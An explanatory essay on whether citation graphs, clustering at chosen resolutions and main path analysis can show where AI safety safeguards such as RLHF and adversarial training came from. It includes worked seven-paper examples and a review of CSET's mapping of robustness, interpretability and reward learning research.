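# Citation tracing as evidence of where AI safety techniques came from

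## What would a citation trail have to show about a technique's origin?

Citation tracing means following the references in research papers back to earlier papers to find out where an idea came from. In AI safety, it bears on an argument about who deserves credit for the safeguards that developers build into frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Academics who published on the reliability of machine learning can claim to have supplied those safeguards, and so can a smaller community of researchers that formed around the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

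*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards applied in layers. During training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on a reward learned from those judgements. They also use adversarial training, devising attacks and teaching the model to refuse them. Classifiers then screen the finished product's inputs and outputs, with further monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a similar list for its Astra model: trained refusals, safety classifiers, classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and monitoring of its written reasoning. The post has no reference list, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out who first thought of these techniques.

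*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that academia contributes a lot to AI safety. Its author estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, guessed what share of their work bore on safety, and reduced the weight of that work by 80% relative to research aimed directly at advanced AI. The estimated academic contribution was still of the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated safety groups, or larger. As a check, the author listed academic forerunners, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing), TAMER (a 2009 method for training an agent on a person's live feedback), and adversarial training.

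A commenter named Buck disagreed. He credited the dedicated groups with something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, arguing that research aimed at other goals probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He also pointed out that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then named two recent ones from the safety groups that its author thought more significant. The author replied that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind. Both estimates are guesses about work on controlling far more advanced AI, so they don't show who invented the classifiers in a current product.

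There are at least two further accounts of RLHF's origin. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, credits alignment researchers with applying RLHF to language models, but adds that their papers differ little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have produced. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique partly to recent literature and partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. These accounts can all be true, which suggests that asking where a technique came from involves more than one question.

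Where a technique came from matters to people who fund or choose research. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and the UK's AI Security Institute as grantmakers in the field, and two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors. A grant to a specialist alignment group adds less than it appears to if university departments produce useful safeguards unprompted, and may add more if they don't. The forum post's author doubted that the correction would change anyone's priorities much, since safety work of all kinds was still tiny compared with investment in capabilities. A technique's origin also matters for assigning blame, and *What just happened?* tells the history of RLHF to hold alignment researchers accountable for speeding up AI.

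Citations are easy to count, but they only show which papers other researchers listed, not which papers' techniques reached a deployed model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* covers 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and measures importance by citations per year. Among papers with known affiliations, those with an author at a frontier lab made up 36.3% of the total but 52.0% of the highly cited group. The post disclaims any causal reading of these figures, though a funder might still take them as a reason to back work inside the labs.

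### References, dependence and lineage

Each work that a document lists is one of its references, and the listed work receives a citation. A citation graph has a point for each document and an arrow from each document to every work it lists. The number of arrows leaving a document is the length of its reference list, provided the database holds every work on the list, and the number arriving is its citation count. Documents can rarely list work that doesn't exist yet, so nearly all the arrows point back in time and the graph looks rather like a family tree. Algorithms can sort the graph into clusters or find its busiest chain, but they use only the arrows to do so.

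Later work depends on earlier work when it uses an idea, method or result from that work, whether or not it cites the source. A technique's lineage is the earlier work that its makers drew on, directly or through other work. A lineage has no natural starting point, so Lambert can trace one back to optimal control while other writers stop at a paper from the last decade.

A chain of references doesn't necessarily show that the last paper depends on the first, even if each paper depends on the one it cites. Suppose paper B took a dataset from paper A, and paper C later took an algorithm from paper B that has nothing to do with the dataset. C cites B and B cites A, but C does not depend on A. The evidence is weaker still if some of the references don't reflect real dependence. If 60% of references did (an invented figure) and the links were independent of one another, all three links in a three-link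 chain would reflect real dependence only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time.

### Two communities that share members

Academic machine learning safety is work on robustness, interpretability, anomaly detection and similar problems, published through ordinary machine learning venues. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The vocabulary of the titles and abstracts fell into four groups: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning that is robust to noise, and adversarial attacks and defences. The largest set of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. They see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. Their search terms included any word beginning with "robust", but they kept only papers that gave safe AI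 as part of their motivation. Choices like these affect the apparent size of academic safety a good deal.

The alignment community consists of researchers motivated by risks from advanced AI, who often publish on forums, blogs and company sites as well as in papers. Its best-known forums are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the community develops and passes on its ideas: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Of these, only research papers reliably include reference lists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage but perhaps also lacking some of its strengths.

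The two groups share many members. The Effective Altruism Forum post estimated that perhaps a third of the dedicated groups' work took place at universities, and it counted that third on the alignment side to avoid double counting. According to *What just happened?*, John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for practical safety research, while working mainly on reinforcement learning in general. The same essay describes the InstructGPT paper, in which OpenAI trained language models with human feedback to follow instructions, as the work of alignment researchers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include it in their table of influential safety papers. *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, places the origin of the whole subfield at the intersection of theoretical AI safety research and practical machine learning.

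Sorting by venue or employer therefore doesn't separate the two. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues, and 18.2% concerned alignment training. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and attributes 438 safety and reliability papers to academic institutions and 255 to companies. Alignment researchers work at both kinds of institution.

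### Four claims about an origin

When someone writes that a safeguard "came from" earlier research, the statement can mean any of the following:

- The later authors knew the earlier work.
- They used it.
- It was their main source.
- Without it, the technique would have come later or not at all.

An invented example illustrates how much a reference can reveal about a technique's origin. A company publishes a paper on a detector that reads a chatbot's internal activity and cuts off dangerous answers. One of its thirty references is a 2016 university paper on spotting unusual inputs, which the introduction mentions in passing along with five others. The methods section explains that the team copied its training procedure from a 2019 paper, also in the references. But the idea for the detector came from a forum post that one team member had read and nobody thought to cite. A rival company was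 also four months away from releasing a very similar detector.

The reference to the 2016 paper is decent evidence that the citing authors knew of it, though they may have copied the reference from another paper's list without reading the work itself. The methods section provides evidence that they used the 2019 paper. A citation graph represents both citations with identical arrows, so establishing use requires reading the text or comparing the equations or code.

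The list of thirty is misleading about the main source because the main source isn't on it. Ranking a team's sources requires knowing all of them, including the ones nobody wrote down. Interviews, emails and early drafts might show which source mattered most.

Whether the detector would have appeared anyway depends on the rival's progress, and the paper's references give no evidence of that. We would need to know how close other teams were, when they started, and whether they had drawn on the same forum post. The last of these matters a great deal in the RLHF dispute. *What just happened?* observes, about the launch of ChatGPT, that the people most likely to have done the same thing elsewhere were also alignment researchers, at least nominally. Removing one team may then change very little, while removing the whole community could change a lot. People who argue about whether RLHF "would have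 happened anyway" don't always specify which they mean.

Each of the four claims has to be judged separately, because a stronger one can be true when a weaker one is false. An engineer who calls a function from a software library uses the research behind it, often without knowing that the research exists. A team's main source can be dispensable, as the forum post would be if the rival had hit on the idea independently. The team may still have needed a minor source that supplied the one trick that made the system fast enough to run.

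### Missing links and empty links

A citation trail can misrepresent a technique's origin by omitting work the technique depended on or by including work it did not depend on.

Links missing from a citation trail are easy to find in the recollections of people who were present. ChatGPT apparently inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that let a model browse the web, according to *What just happened?*. Code can pass from one team to another without anyone writing a reference. The same essay mentions a long document on what large amounts of computing power would achieve, which Dario Amodei wrote around 2018 while at OpenAI and never released. It also mentions a similar talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019. Both were about the pace of AI progress rather than any one safeguard, but a safeguard could spread in the same ways.

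Empty links arise because authors cite work for many reasons besides debt to it, such as giving background, being polite or supporting a point they already hold. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) may be a mild case. It recommends that conferences sort alignment papers by subarea and supports this with a 2025 study of "citation patterns". The abstract of that study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and a co-author, 2025), reports on who writes papers with whom. The mismatch may only be loose wording, but the reference looks more like support for the recommendation than its source, and a citation count gives it the same weight as any other.

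The two errors probably don't cancel out, even in a large sample. Missing links, where an influence goes uncited, should affect the alignment community most, because it circulates ideas in forum posts, documents and conversation. Empty links, where a citation reflects no influence, should favour academic machine learning, because its literature is large, respectable and easy to look up. Both errors would then tilt a count in academia's favour, although a famous alignment paper can also collect citations from people who took nothing from it.

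### What the databases hold

The tilt also depends on which documents the graph includes. Tracing a safeguard back to its origin may require following citations through journal and conference papers, preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), company reports, system cards and forum posts. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards, company reports and forum posts are grey literature, meaning writing outside journals and conference proceedings.

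Citation tracing is safest for journal and conference papers, because coverage of preprints varies between databases. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, which hold mostly peer-reviewed work, and found 2,666 papers before screening. To catch influential preprints, they had to search outwards from 11 well-known papers. This added 117 papers, but they acknowledge that they probably still missed important ones. Other databases include preprints directly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a public map of science on a corpus of over 287 million publications. ETO's *Documentation* lists published articles, preprints and conference papers among the kinds of document it uses. ETO warns that its coverage of Chinese-language research is thin and advises caution about data from the last one or two years, which is a long time in a field where safeguards change with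 each model.

Citation graphs cover grey literature less well. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from their review and list this as a limitation. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* did include blog posts, but it has citation counts for only 409 of its 521 entries. System cards and company web posts don't obviously fit any of the categories ETO names, though a company can get a report covered by also posting it as a preprint. For a model like Astra, the public account of its safeguards is a web page and a system card, so a citation graph that includes neither offers no starting point for tracing them.

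## How are citations turned into clusters and lines of descent?

A citation database records which documents cite which. Clustering methods use these records to sort documents into research clusters, groups of papers with stronger citation links to one another than to other papers. Main path analysis picks out a single chain of documents along which an idea may have developed.

Take seven papers, A to G, in order of publication. A comes from a university machine learning group and B from an alignment group. C cites A, D cites A and B, E cites C and D, and F cites D. G, which describes a finished safeguard, cites E and F. Any influence behind these eight references runs from the older paper to the newer one: A→C, A→D, B→D, C→E, D→E, D→F, E→G and F→G.

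### Three measures of relatedness

Clustering starts with a score for how closely each pair of papers is related. The simplest measure is direct citation, which counts two papers as related if either cites the other. The example has eight such pairs. E and F aren't one of them, although both cite D and G cites both.

Bibliographic coupling counts the references two papers share, and co-citation counts the later papers that cite them both. *Connectivity in a Citation Network* (Hummon and Doreian, 1989) traces coupling to a 1963 paper by Kessler and co-citation to a 1973 paper by Small. In the example, coupling relates C to D, which both cite A, and E to F, which both cite D. Co-citation relates A to B (D cites both), C to D (E cites both) and E to F (G cites both).

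C and D are related under both measures, but they were coupled as soon as both were published and were co-cited only once E appeared. Hummon and Doreian call coupling "entirely static", because it depends only on the two papers' own bibliographies. Co-citation changes as later authors cite old papers in new combinations. Suppose an eighth paper is published with D as its only reference. Coupling relates it to E and F immediately, but co-citation doesn't relate it to any paper until someone cites the two together.

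Coupling is therefore the better choice for placing recent work. But it depends on a document's own references, so it favours papers with long reference lists, especially surveys. It can't place a document with no references, such as OpenAI's post on the safeguards for Astra. Co-citation could place the post if the database included it and enough later papers cited it, though co-citation generally favours papers that are already well known.

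Large maps have often used direct citation, largely because it takes little computation. In *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, Waltman and van Eck (2012) found 97.6 million citation links among 10.2 million publications from 2001 to 2010. They estimated that a set of about that size might contain billions of coupling links, too many for their computer's memory. They consider the reliance on direct citation their method's main weakness and expect adding coupling to improve the results.

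### Choosing the groups

The clustering procedure begins by ignoring the direction of each citation. In Waltman and van Eck's notation, cᵢⱼ equals 1 if either of the papers i and j cites the other, and 0 if neither does. They then normalise the links, dividing each one by the paper's total number of links:

aᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

In the example, D has four links (to A, B, E and F) and B has only one (to D), so B's relatedness to D is 1, while D's relatedness to B is ¼. Every paper's scores add up to 1, so each paper has the same total weight. Without this correction, fields with long reference lists, such as cell biology, would count for more than fields with short ones, such as mathematics (both are Waltman and van Eck's examples).

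The next step is to choose the grouping that gives the highest value of a quality function:

Q = Σ (aᵢⱼ − γ), summed over all pairs of papers in the same group

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. Putting B and D together adds 1 + ¼ − 2γ to Q. Putting A and G together adds −2γ, because no citation links them. Every pair in a group subtracts 2γ from Q, and only linked pairs can offset that. Merging two groups raises Q only if the average relatedness between their members exceeds γ.

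The number γ is the resolution, and whoever makes the map chooses it. If all seven papers form one group, the relatedness scores add up to 7 and there are 42 ordered pairs, so Q = 7 − 42γ. That is the best result available when γ is small. As γ rises, the unlinked pairs cost more and the group breaks up:

| Resolution γ | Grouping with the highest Q | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ABCDEFG | 4.90 |
| 0.15 | AC, BD, EFG (tied with ACE, BD, FG) | 2.58 |
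| 0.30 | AC, BD, E, FG | 1.45 |
| 0.70 | Seven separate papers | 0.00 |

The university paper A and the alignment paper B belong to the same cluster at a resolution of 0.05 but to different clusters at 0.15, though no reference has changed. D cites A and B equally but joins B's cluster, because B has no other link and the normalisation gives that one link its full weight.

The tie at 0.15 comes from ignoring the direction of the citations. Without the arrows, A and C connect to the rest of the network exactly as F and G do, so there is no basis for choosing which pair E should join. Real networks are rarely this symmetrical, but they contain many near-ties. There are also far too many possible groupings to try, so Waltman and van Eck use a partly random search that gets close to the maximum. They ran it 500 times at their finest level of detail and 10,000 times at each of two coarser levels,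 keeping the best result each time.

They clustered the literature at three levels of resolution, getting 20 clusters with γ set to 8 × 10⁻⁸, 672 with 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 22,412 with 5 × 10⁻⁵. At each level they also set a minimum cluster size and moved papers from undersized clusters into the most closely related large one. One of the 672 clusters covers large parts of information science. At the finest level it splits into smaller clusters, including ones on searching behaviour, bibliometric indicators, the mapping of science, the study of web links, and the foundations of the field.

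Waltman and van Eck don't claim that their resolution values are optimal. They spent considerable time adjusting them, especially at the coarsest level, and rejected some because the results looked wrong, for example when neuroscience and the social sciences fell into one cluster. That seems reasonable for building a library catalogue, but it is a problem when the clusters are used to settle an argument, because a researcher who expects alignment and academic machine learning to be separate fields can raise γ until they separate. Anyone who claims that they form separate clusters should report the γ used, and preferably results at several other values.

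Papers with few links cause a different problem, because they can end up in the wrong cluster. At Waltman and van Eck's finest level, a cluster on the mapping of science holds 417 publications, about the average for that level. Nearly all of those at its centre fit the topic, but some at its edge deal with software quality or science policy. Waltman and van Eck attribute this to the reliance on direct citations, which can make a paper's place in the map depend on one or two links.

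Another 0.8 million publications, or 7.6% of the original set, had too few connections to enter the map, and 91% of those had no link to any other publication in the data. Coverage was worst for 2001, because many references in that year's papers were to work from before the period. Coverage also varied by field. The map left out 34.7% of political science publications, which suggests that this method would trace research on AI governance poorly.

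### The settings behind CSET's map

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has built a map of science that covers all fields, including AI. It describes a research cluster as a set of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other clusters. To make the clusters, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, 2021) combined four databases and kept about 55 million articles that had at least one reference and at least one citation. They then applied the Leiden algorithm, a widely used clustering method, to the direct citations between those articles.

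The Leiden algorithm searches for a grouping with high modularity, which Rahkovsky and colleagues define as the density of links inside clusters minus the density expected if papers were assigned to clusters at random. This definition differs slightly from the function Q above, but the map's makers still had to choose a resolution. They tried 20 values between 1 × 10⁻²⁰ and 9 × 10⁻² and settled on 1.615 × 10⁻⁴, because it brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred articles. Because they chose the size of the clusters in advance, it isn't a finding about how scientists organise themselves.

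The algorithm produced about 224,000 clusters. The team dissolved clusters with fewer than 50 articles, which tended to change from run to run, leaving 126,915. They then assigned each article without a cluster, including very recent ones and ones with references but no citations, to the cluster it had the most links with. The finished map held 104.9 million articles.

Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the clusters against 1.6 million review articles, assuming that a review's reference list reflects one expert's idea of a coherent topic. On average, 24.3% of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. That is a high share for a map with over a hundred thousand clusters, but about three quarters of the references still fell outside the cluster. In a later CSET report, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that citation-based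 clusters "do not neatly correspond to specific topics".

The average in the review test hardly changed when the team repeated the clustering with different random starting points. The team also used past data to test how well they could forecast which clusters would grow fastest, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. Across random starts, the score stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 for all clusters together but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 for AI clusters, mainly because different runs put different papers in them. A map that is stable overall can therefore still be unreliable about a particular group of AI papers.

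Since December 2025, CSET's clusters have been based on text as well as citations, according to ETO, which publishes the current map. A language model measures how similar papers' titles and abstracts are, and the Leiden algorithm groups the papers using a network that combines those similarities with citation links. This should help with papers that have few references. However, two papers can now share a cluster because they use the same vocabulary, even if no citations link them, so the new clusters are weaker evidence of who drew on whom.

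To make the clusters more stable, ETO also leaves some papers out of the first round of sorting, including all those less than 1,000 days old, and attaches them afterwards. The date 1,000 days before December 2025 falls in March 2023, so papers on safeguards published since then did not help form the clusters they now belong to. If a new specialty has appeared in that time, the map has probably spread its papers across older clusters.

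The map also doesn't show how a field developed. ETO describes it as a snapshot that doesn't capture clusters branching or merging over time, and each update recalculates the structure from scratch. To establish an order of descent, researchers need a method that keeps track of which paper cites which.

### Main path analysis

Hummon and Doreian proposed a method for studying the links in a citation network instead of sorting its papers into groups. They measured a link's importance by the number of routes through the network that use it, and they suspected that the most heavily used chain would be the main stream of a literature. They tried the method on 40 milestones in the history of DNA research, where it produced a chain of ten papers.

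The method needs a network without loops. In the DNA data, two papers from 1956 cited each other, so Hummon and Doreian deleted one of the two links. Loops are probably more common in AI research, where people post drafts and revise them after reading one another's.

The next step is to give each link a weight. The simplest version, usually called the search path count, multiplies two numbers. For a link from u to v, these are the number of routes from the oldest papers to u and the number of routes from v to the newest papers. An oldest paper counts as having one route to itself, and so does a newest one. In the example, the oldest papers are A and B and the newest is G:

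| Link | Routes from the oldest papers to its start | Routes from its end to G | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A→D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B→D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C→E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D→E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D→F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E→G | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| F→G | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each link's weight is the number of routes from an oldest paper to G that pass along it. The network has five such routes, and E→G has the highest weight because three of them use it: A-C-E-G, A-D-E-G and B-D-E-G.

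The weights add up to 7 along both A-D-E-G and B-D-E-G, 6 along each of the two routes through F, and 5 along A-C-E-G. The main path therefore starts at either A or B and continues through D and E to G.

This history omits C, although E cites it. The method gives C a low score because it has only one reference and one citation. The score doesn't depend on the paper's content, so C would score just as low if it were E's main source.

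Hummon and Doreian counted routes slightly differently and offered three versions of the weight. One lets a route start at any paper instead of only at the oldest. In the seven-paper example, it gives weights of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 4, and the same two chains have the highest totals, with 11 each. *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* later showed how to compute these weights quickly enough for very large networks.

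Their rule for choosing the chain was also different. They began at one paper, followed the outgoing link with the highest weight, and repeated this at each paper they reached, rather than adding up the weights of whole chains. From A, this rule leads to D but gives no way to choose between D→E and D→F, because their weights are equal. Comparing whole chains breaks the tie, since E→G has a higher weight than F→G. In a larger network, the two rules can produce quite different histories, because a first link with a high weight may lead to a branch with low weights.

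The step-by-step rule also makes a main path look more inevitable than it is. Hummon and Doreian repeated their search from each of the 31 milestones with a later link, and all but four of the resulting chains joined the same main path. But under the rule, the next step from a given paper is the same however the search got there, so any chain that reaches the main path must follow it to the end. The agreement shows that most of the DNA papers eventually lead to the main path, but it doesn't amount to 27 separate confirmations.

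Multiplying routes also favours surveys. Suppose a survey cites 100 papers that have no earlier links in the data, and 100 of the newest papers cite it. It lies on 100 × 100 = 10,000 routes. A paper that introduced a new technique, with three such references and the same 100 citations, lies on 300. The main path may well run through the survey, even if it only describes other people's work. Adding up the weights also favours longer chains, because every extra link increases the total.

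### One missing reference

Now suppose D doesn't cite B, perhaps because B was read as a forum post and nobody thought to cite it. B then has no links, and the weights of the remaining seven links become 1 for A→C, 2 for A→D, 1 each for C→E, D→E and D→F, 2 for E→G and 1 for F→G. The single heaviest chain is now A-D-E-G, with a score of 5. The alignment group no longer appears in the history, and the university group looks like the only source of the safeguard. The result looks more decisive than the original, which had two possible starting points, and nothing in it suggests that a paper is missing. Clustering doesn't help, because Waltman and van Eck's procedure would exclude a paper with no links.

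If D had left out A instead, B-D-E-G would have been the main path, with the same score of 5. A would still be in the network, through C, but not on the main path. In this example, one entry in D's reference list determines whether the safeguard appears to come from academic machine learning or from the alignment community.

A missing document does more damage than a missing reference. If D is a forum post that the database doesn't hold, all four of its links disappear. Four links remain (A→C, C→E, E→G and F→G), each with a weight of 1, and the heaviest chain is A-C-E-G. C, which dropped out of the full history, is now on the main line of descent. F has lost its only reference and looks like an original contribution, and B is missing again because it has no links left.

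References also go missing when a database fails to match an entry in a reference list to a document it holds, which can happen when a title is misspelt, shortened or translated. Rahkovsky and colleagues give a match rate of about 75% for Web of Science, one of the standard citation databases, but only about 50% for references to non-Chinese works in a large Chinese database. Losing a quarter of the references in the small example network would mean losing two of the eight. Missing references affect the overall shape of a large network less because other routes connect its papers, but the early history of a new technique often consists of a handful of papers with few links between them.

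### What a cluster and a main path mean

A cluster shows which papers cite one another. If alignment papers and academic machine learning papers fall into separate clusters at a wide range of resolutions, each group mostly cites its own work. One group could still have taken its best idea from the other, because that borrowing may appear in the data as a single reference, like D's reference to B, and clustering depends on the balance of all the links.

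A main path is a hypothesis about the order of descent. The path A-D-E-G suggests that D took something important from A, E from D, and G from E. Someone can check these three links by reading four papers instead of all seven, and in a network of thousands, the path spares them far more reading. The links may turn out to be wrong, and even if all three are right, G doesn't necessarily depend on A.

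Neither method accounts for why a paper was cited, though their developers knew that reasons vary. Hummon and Doreian list self-citation, negative citation, window dressing and flattery as problems with taking citations at face value, but they still treat each link in their network as a dependency. Rahkovsky and colleagues go further and describe a citation link as a researcher's statement that they are building on the cited work. Two of those colleagues, Murdick and Klavans (2026), are more cautious in their later chapter in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, where they call citation patterns a proxy for discovery and recommend reading national comparisons based on them alongside other signals.

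## What did CSET find when it mapped AI safety research by citation?

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched CSET's map of science for research clusters that deal with AI safety. They found eight, holding 15,197 papers, in three areas:

- Robustness research tries to make AI systems work reliably, including under deliberate attack and in unfamiliar conditions.
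- Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a machine learning model.
- Reward learning has a system learn what its objective should be, often from people, instead of having its designers specify the objective directly. RLHF is one example.

Toner and Acharya wanted to know how large this research was, how fast it was growing and which countries produced it, not which papers developers later drew on. Their results are still relevant to the argument over credit because they show which research the map placed alongside reward learning and alongside one of the alignment community's best-known papers.

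### From keywords to clusters

The search terms came from three documents and the papers they cited. The documents were a 2018 blog post by DeepMind's safety researchers, a list of research topics on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The robustness terms included "adversarial example" and "safe exploration". The reward learning terms included "human feedback" and "inverse reinforcement learning", along with some alignment vocabulary, such as "corrigibility" (a system's openness to correction or shutdown) and "wireheading" (a system's tampering with its own reward signal).

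Toner and Acharya first listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their search terms and at least 50% were AI papers. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each, choosing the most cited, the most closely linked to the rest of the cluster, and any reviews. They removed clusters on subjects such as electronic health records and spelling correction, which left 13. (Spelling correction probably appeared because the search terms included "error correction".) Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within 10 percentage points, and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% seemed relevant.

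The 5% threshold is low because the terms only had to locate relevant clusters on the map. Each selected cluster also included papers that described the same problem in different words, which an ordinary keyword search would have missed. CSET then read samples to filter out irrelevant clusters, but no later step could recover a cluster that the terms had missed.

| Area | Cluster | Main content | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
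|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3735 | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | 48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | 83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | 9891 | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | 17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
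| Reward learning | 5424 | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | 24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | 78510 | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Two of the clusters have two estimates because Toner and Acharya's main table and appendix disagree. For cluster 78510, the gap is well within sampling error. For cluster 24156, it is 25 points, while two independent samples with 10-point margins should rarely differ by more than about 14. Most likely, one table kept a figure from an earlier draft. A change in what counted as relevant is a less likely explanation. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to include robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, but cluster 5424 consists mostly of that kind of work, and its estimate is 68% in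 both places.

Cluster 24156 passes the 40% test either way, so the list of eight clusters doesn't change, but the number of relevant papers in Cluster 24156 drops from about 1,100 to about 760. Its description mentions learning from human feedback, so the least certain figure in the study concerns the research closest to RLHF. Acharya (2022), a summary with the same title as the original, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, gives two reward learning clusters instead of three, though the total is still eight.

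### Robustness and interpretability

Adversarial examples dominate the robustness clusters. These are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The two most-cited papers in the area helped introduce the idea. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of a school bus and a fluffy white dog so that their classifier labelled both as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) then proposed an explanation for such errors in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the CSET study. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017.

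Among interpretability papers, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) has more than twice as many citations as any other. It introduced a way to see what the inner layers of an image-recognition network respond to. The United States produced the most papers in both interpretability and robustness. China's output was growing quickly in robustness, while the European Union was a close second in interpretability, perhaps because a 2016 privacy law suggested that people might have a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

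This is good evidence that a substantial literature on attacking neural networks and looking inside them existed before companies began training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Its authors mostly cited one another, and the papers they cited most were about images. Developers could have taken adversarial training from this literature, but the clusters don't establish that they did, because the cluster a 2015 paper belongs to doesn't show whether an engineer drew on it.

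The interpretability search may also have discarded some of the most relevant work. Toner and Acharya dropped a cluster of 548 papers on natural language processing after estimating that only 16% were relevant. They call that figure especially tentative because the cluster included research on how neural networks represent language, which they found hard to separate from interpretability. OpenAI's list of safeguards for Astra includes classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Research on how such models represent language seems a more obvious source for those classifiers than research on image recognition.

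### Reward learning among the robots

All three reward learning clusters fall within research on how people and robots interact. Toner and Acharya find this unsurprising, because reward learning mostly involves reinforcement learning, which researchers had used most in robotics. The most-cited work is a 2009 review by Argall and colleagues, *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes second, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2000, comes third. Papers in these clusters were already appearing steadily in the early 2010s, when the robustness clusters had almost none.

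Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning fits the label "AI safety" less well than the other two areas. They knew of some researchers who worked on it out of worry about giving AI systems the wrong goals. But much of the work in the clusters seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

For the dispute over RLHF, the dates of the earlier research matter more than the motives behind it. Researchers were inferring rewards from human behaviour by 2000, so they could have supplied ideas to the people who later trained language models on human feedback. A method developed to make a household robot more helpful can still end up as a safeguard. Motives do matter to the claim that concern about advanced AI produced this body of work, but the clusters suggest that most of it would have existed without that concern.

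Neither point shows that RLHF came from this work. A survey of robotics has the most citations partly because surveys attract them, and its rank doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used it. The clusters also predate a major update in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so they can't include much of the work on training chatbots with human feedback. Toner and Acharya also warn that some reward learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) might be in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which their search would not have counted. Those papers would be among the most relevant to tracing RLHF.

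### Where "Concrete Problems" ended up

Toner and Acharya found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) outside the eight clusters, in cluster 54141, which they describe as a grab bag of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. The cluster's most-cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that predicted machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. "Concrete Problems" comes second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

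This is an odd place for "Concrete Problems", since Toner and Acharya themselves describe it as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers, meant to turn philosophical worries into technical problems. They estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant to AI safety, which would have narrowly passed their final test, but the cluster had already failed an earlier one because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. They described the cluster in an appendix, so the main count leaves out one of the best-known technical agendas from people worried about advanced AI.

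One explanation is that technical researchers rarely cited the paper and that its readers were mostly people writing about AI risk in general. It would then have had little visible effect on the technical literature. Another is that many technical researchers cited it, but their work was spread across many clusters. A clustering algorithm puts each paper in a single cluster. Suppose a paper received 100 citations from work on AI futures and 30 from each of ten technical clusters (all invented figures). Most of its citations would be technical, but its strongest link would be to the AI futures cluster.

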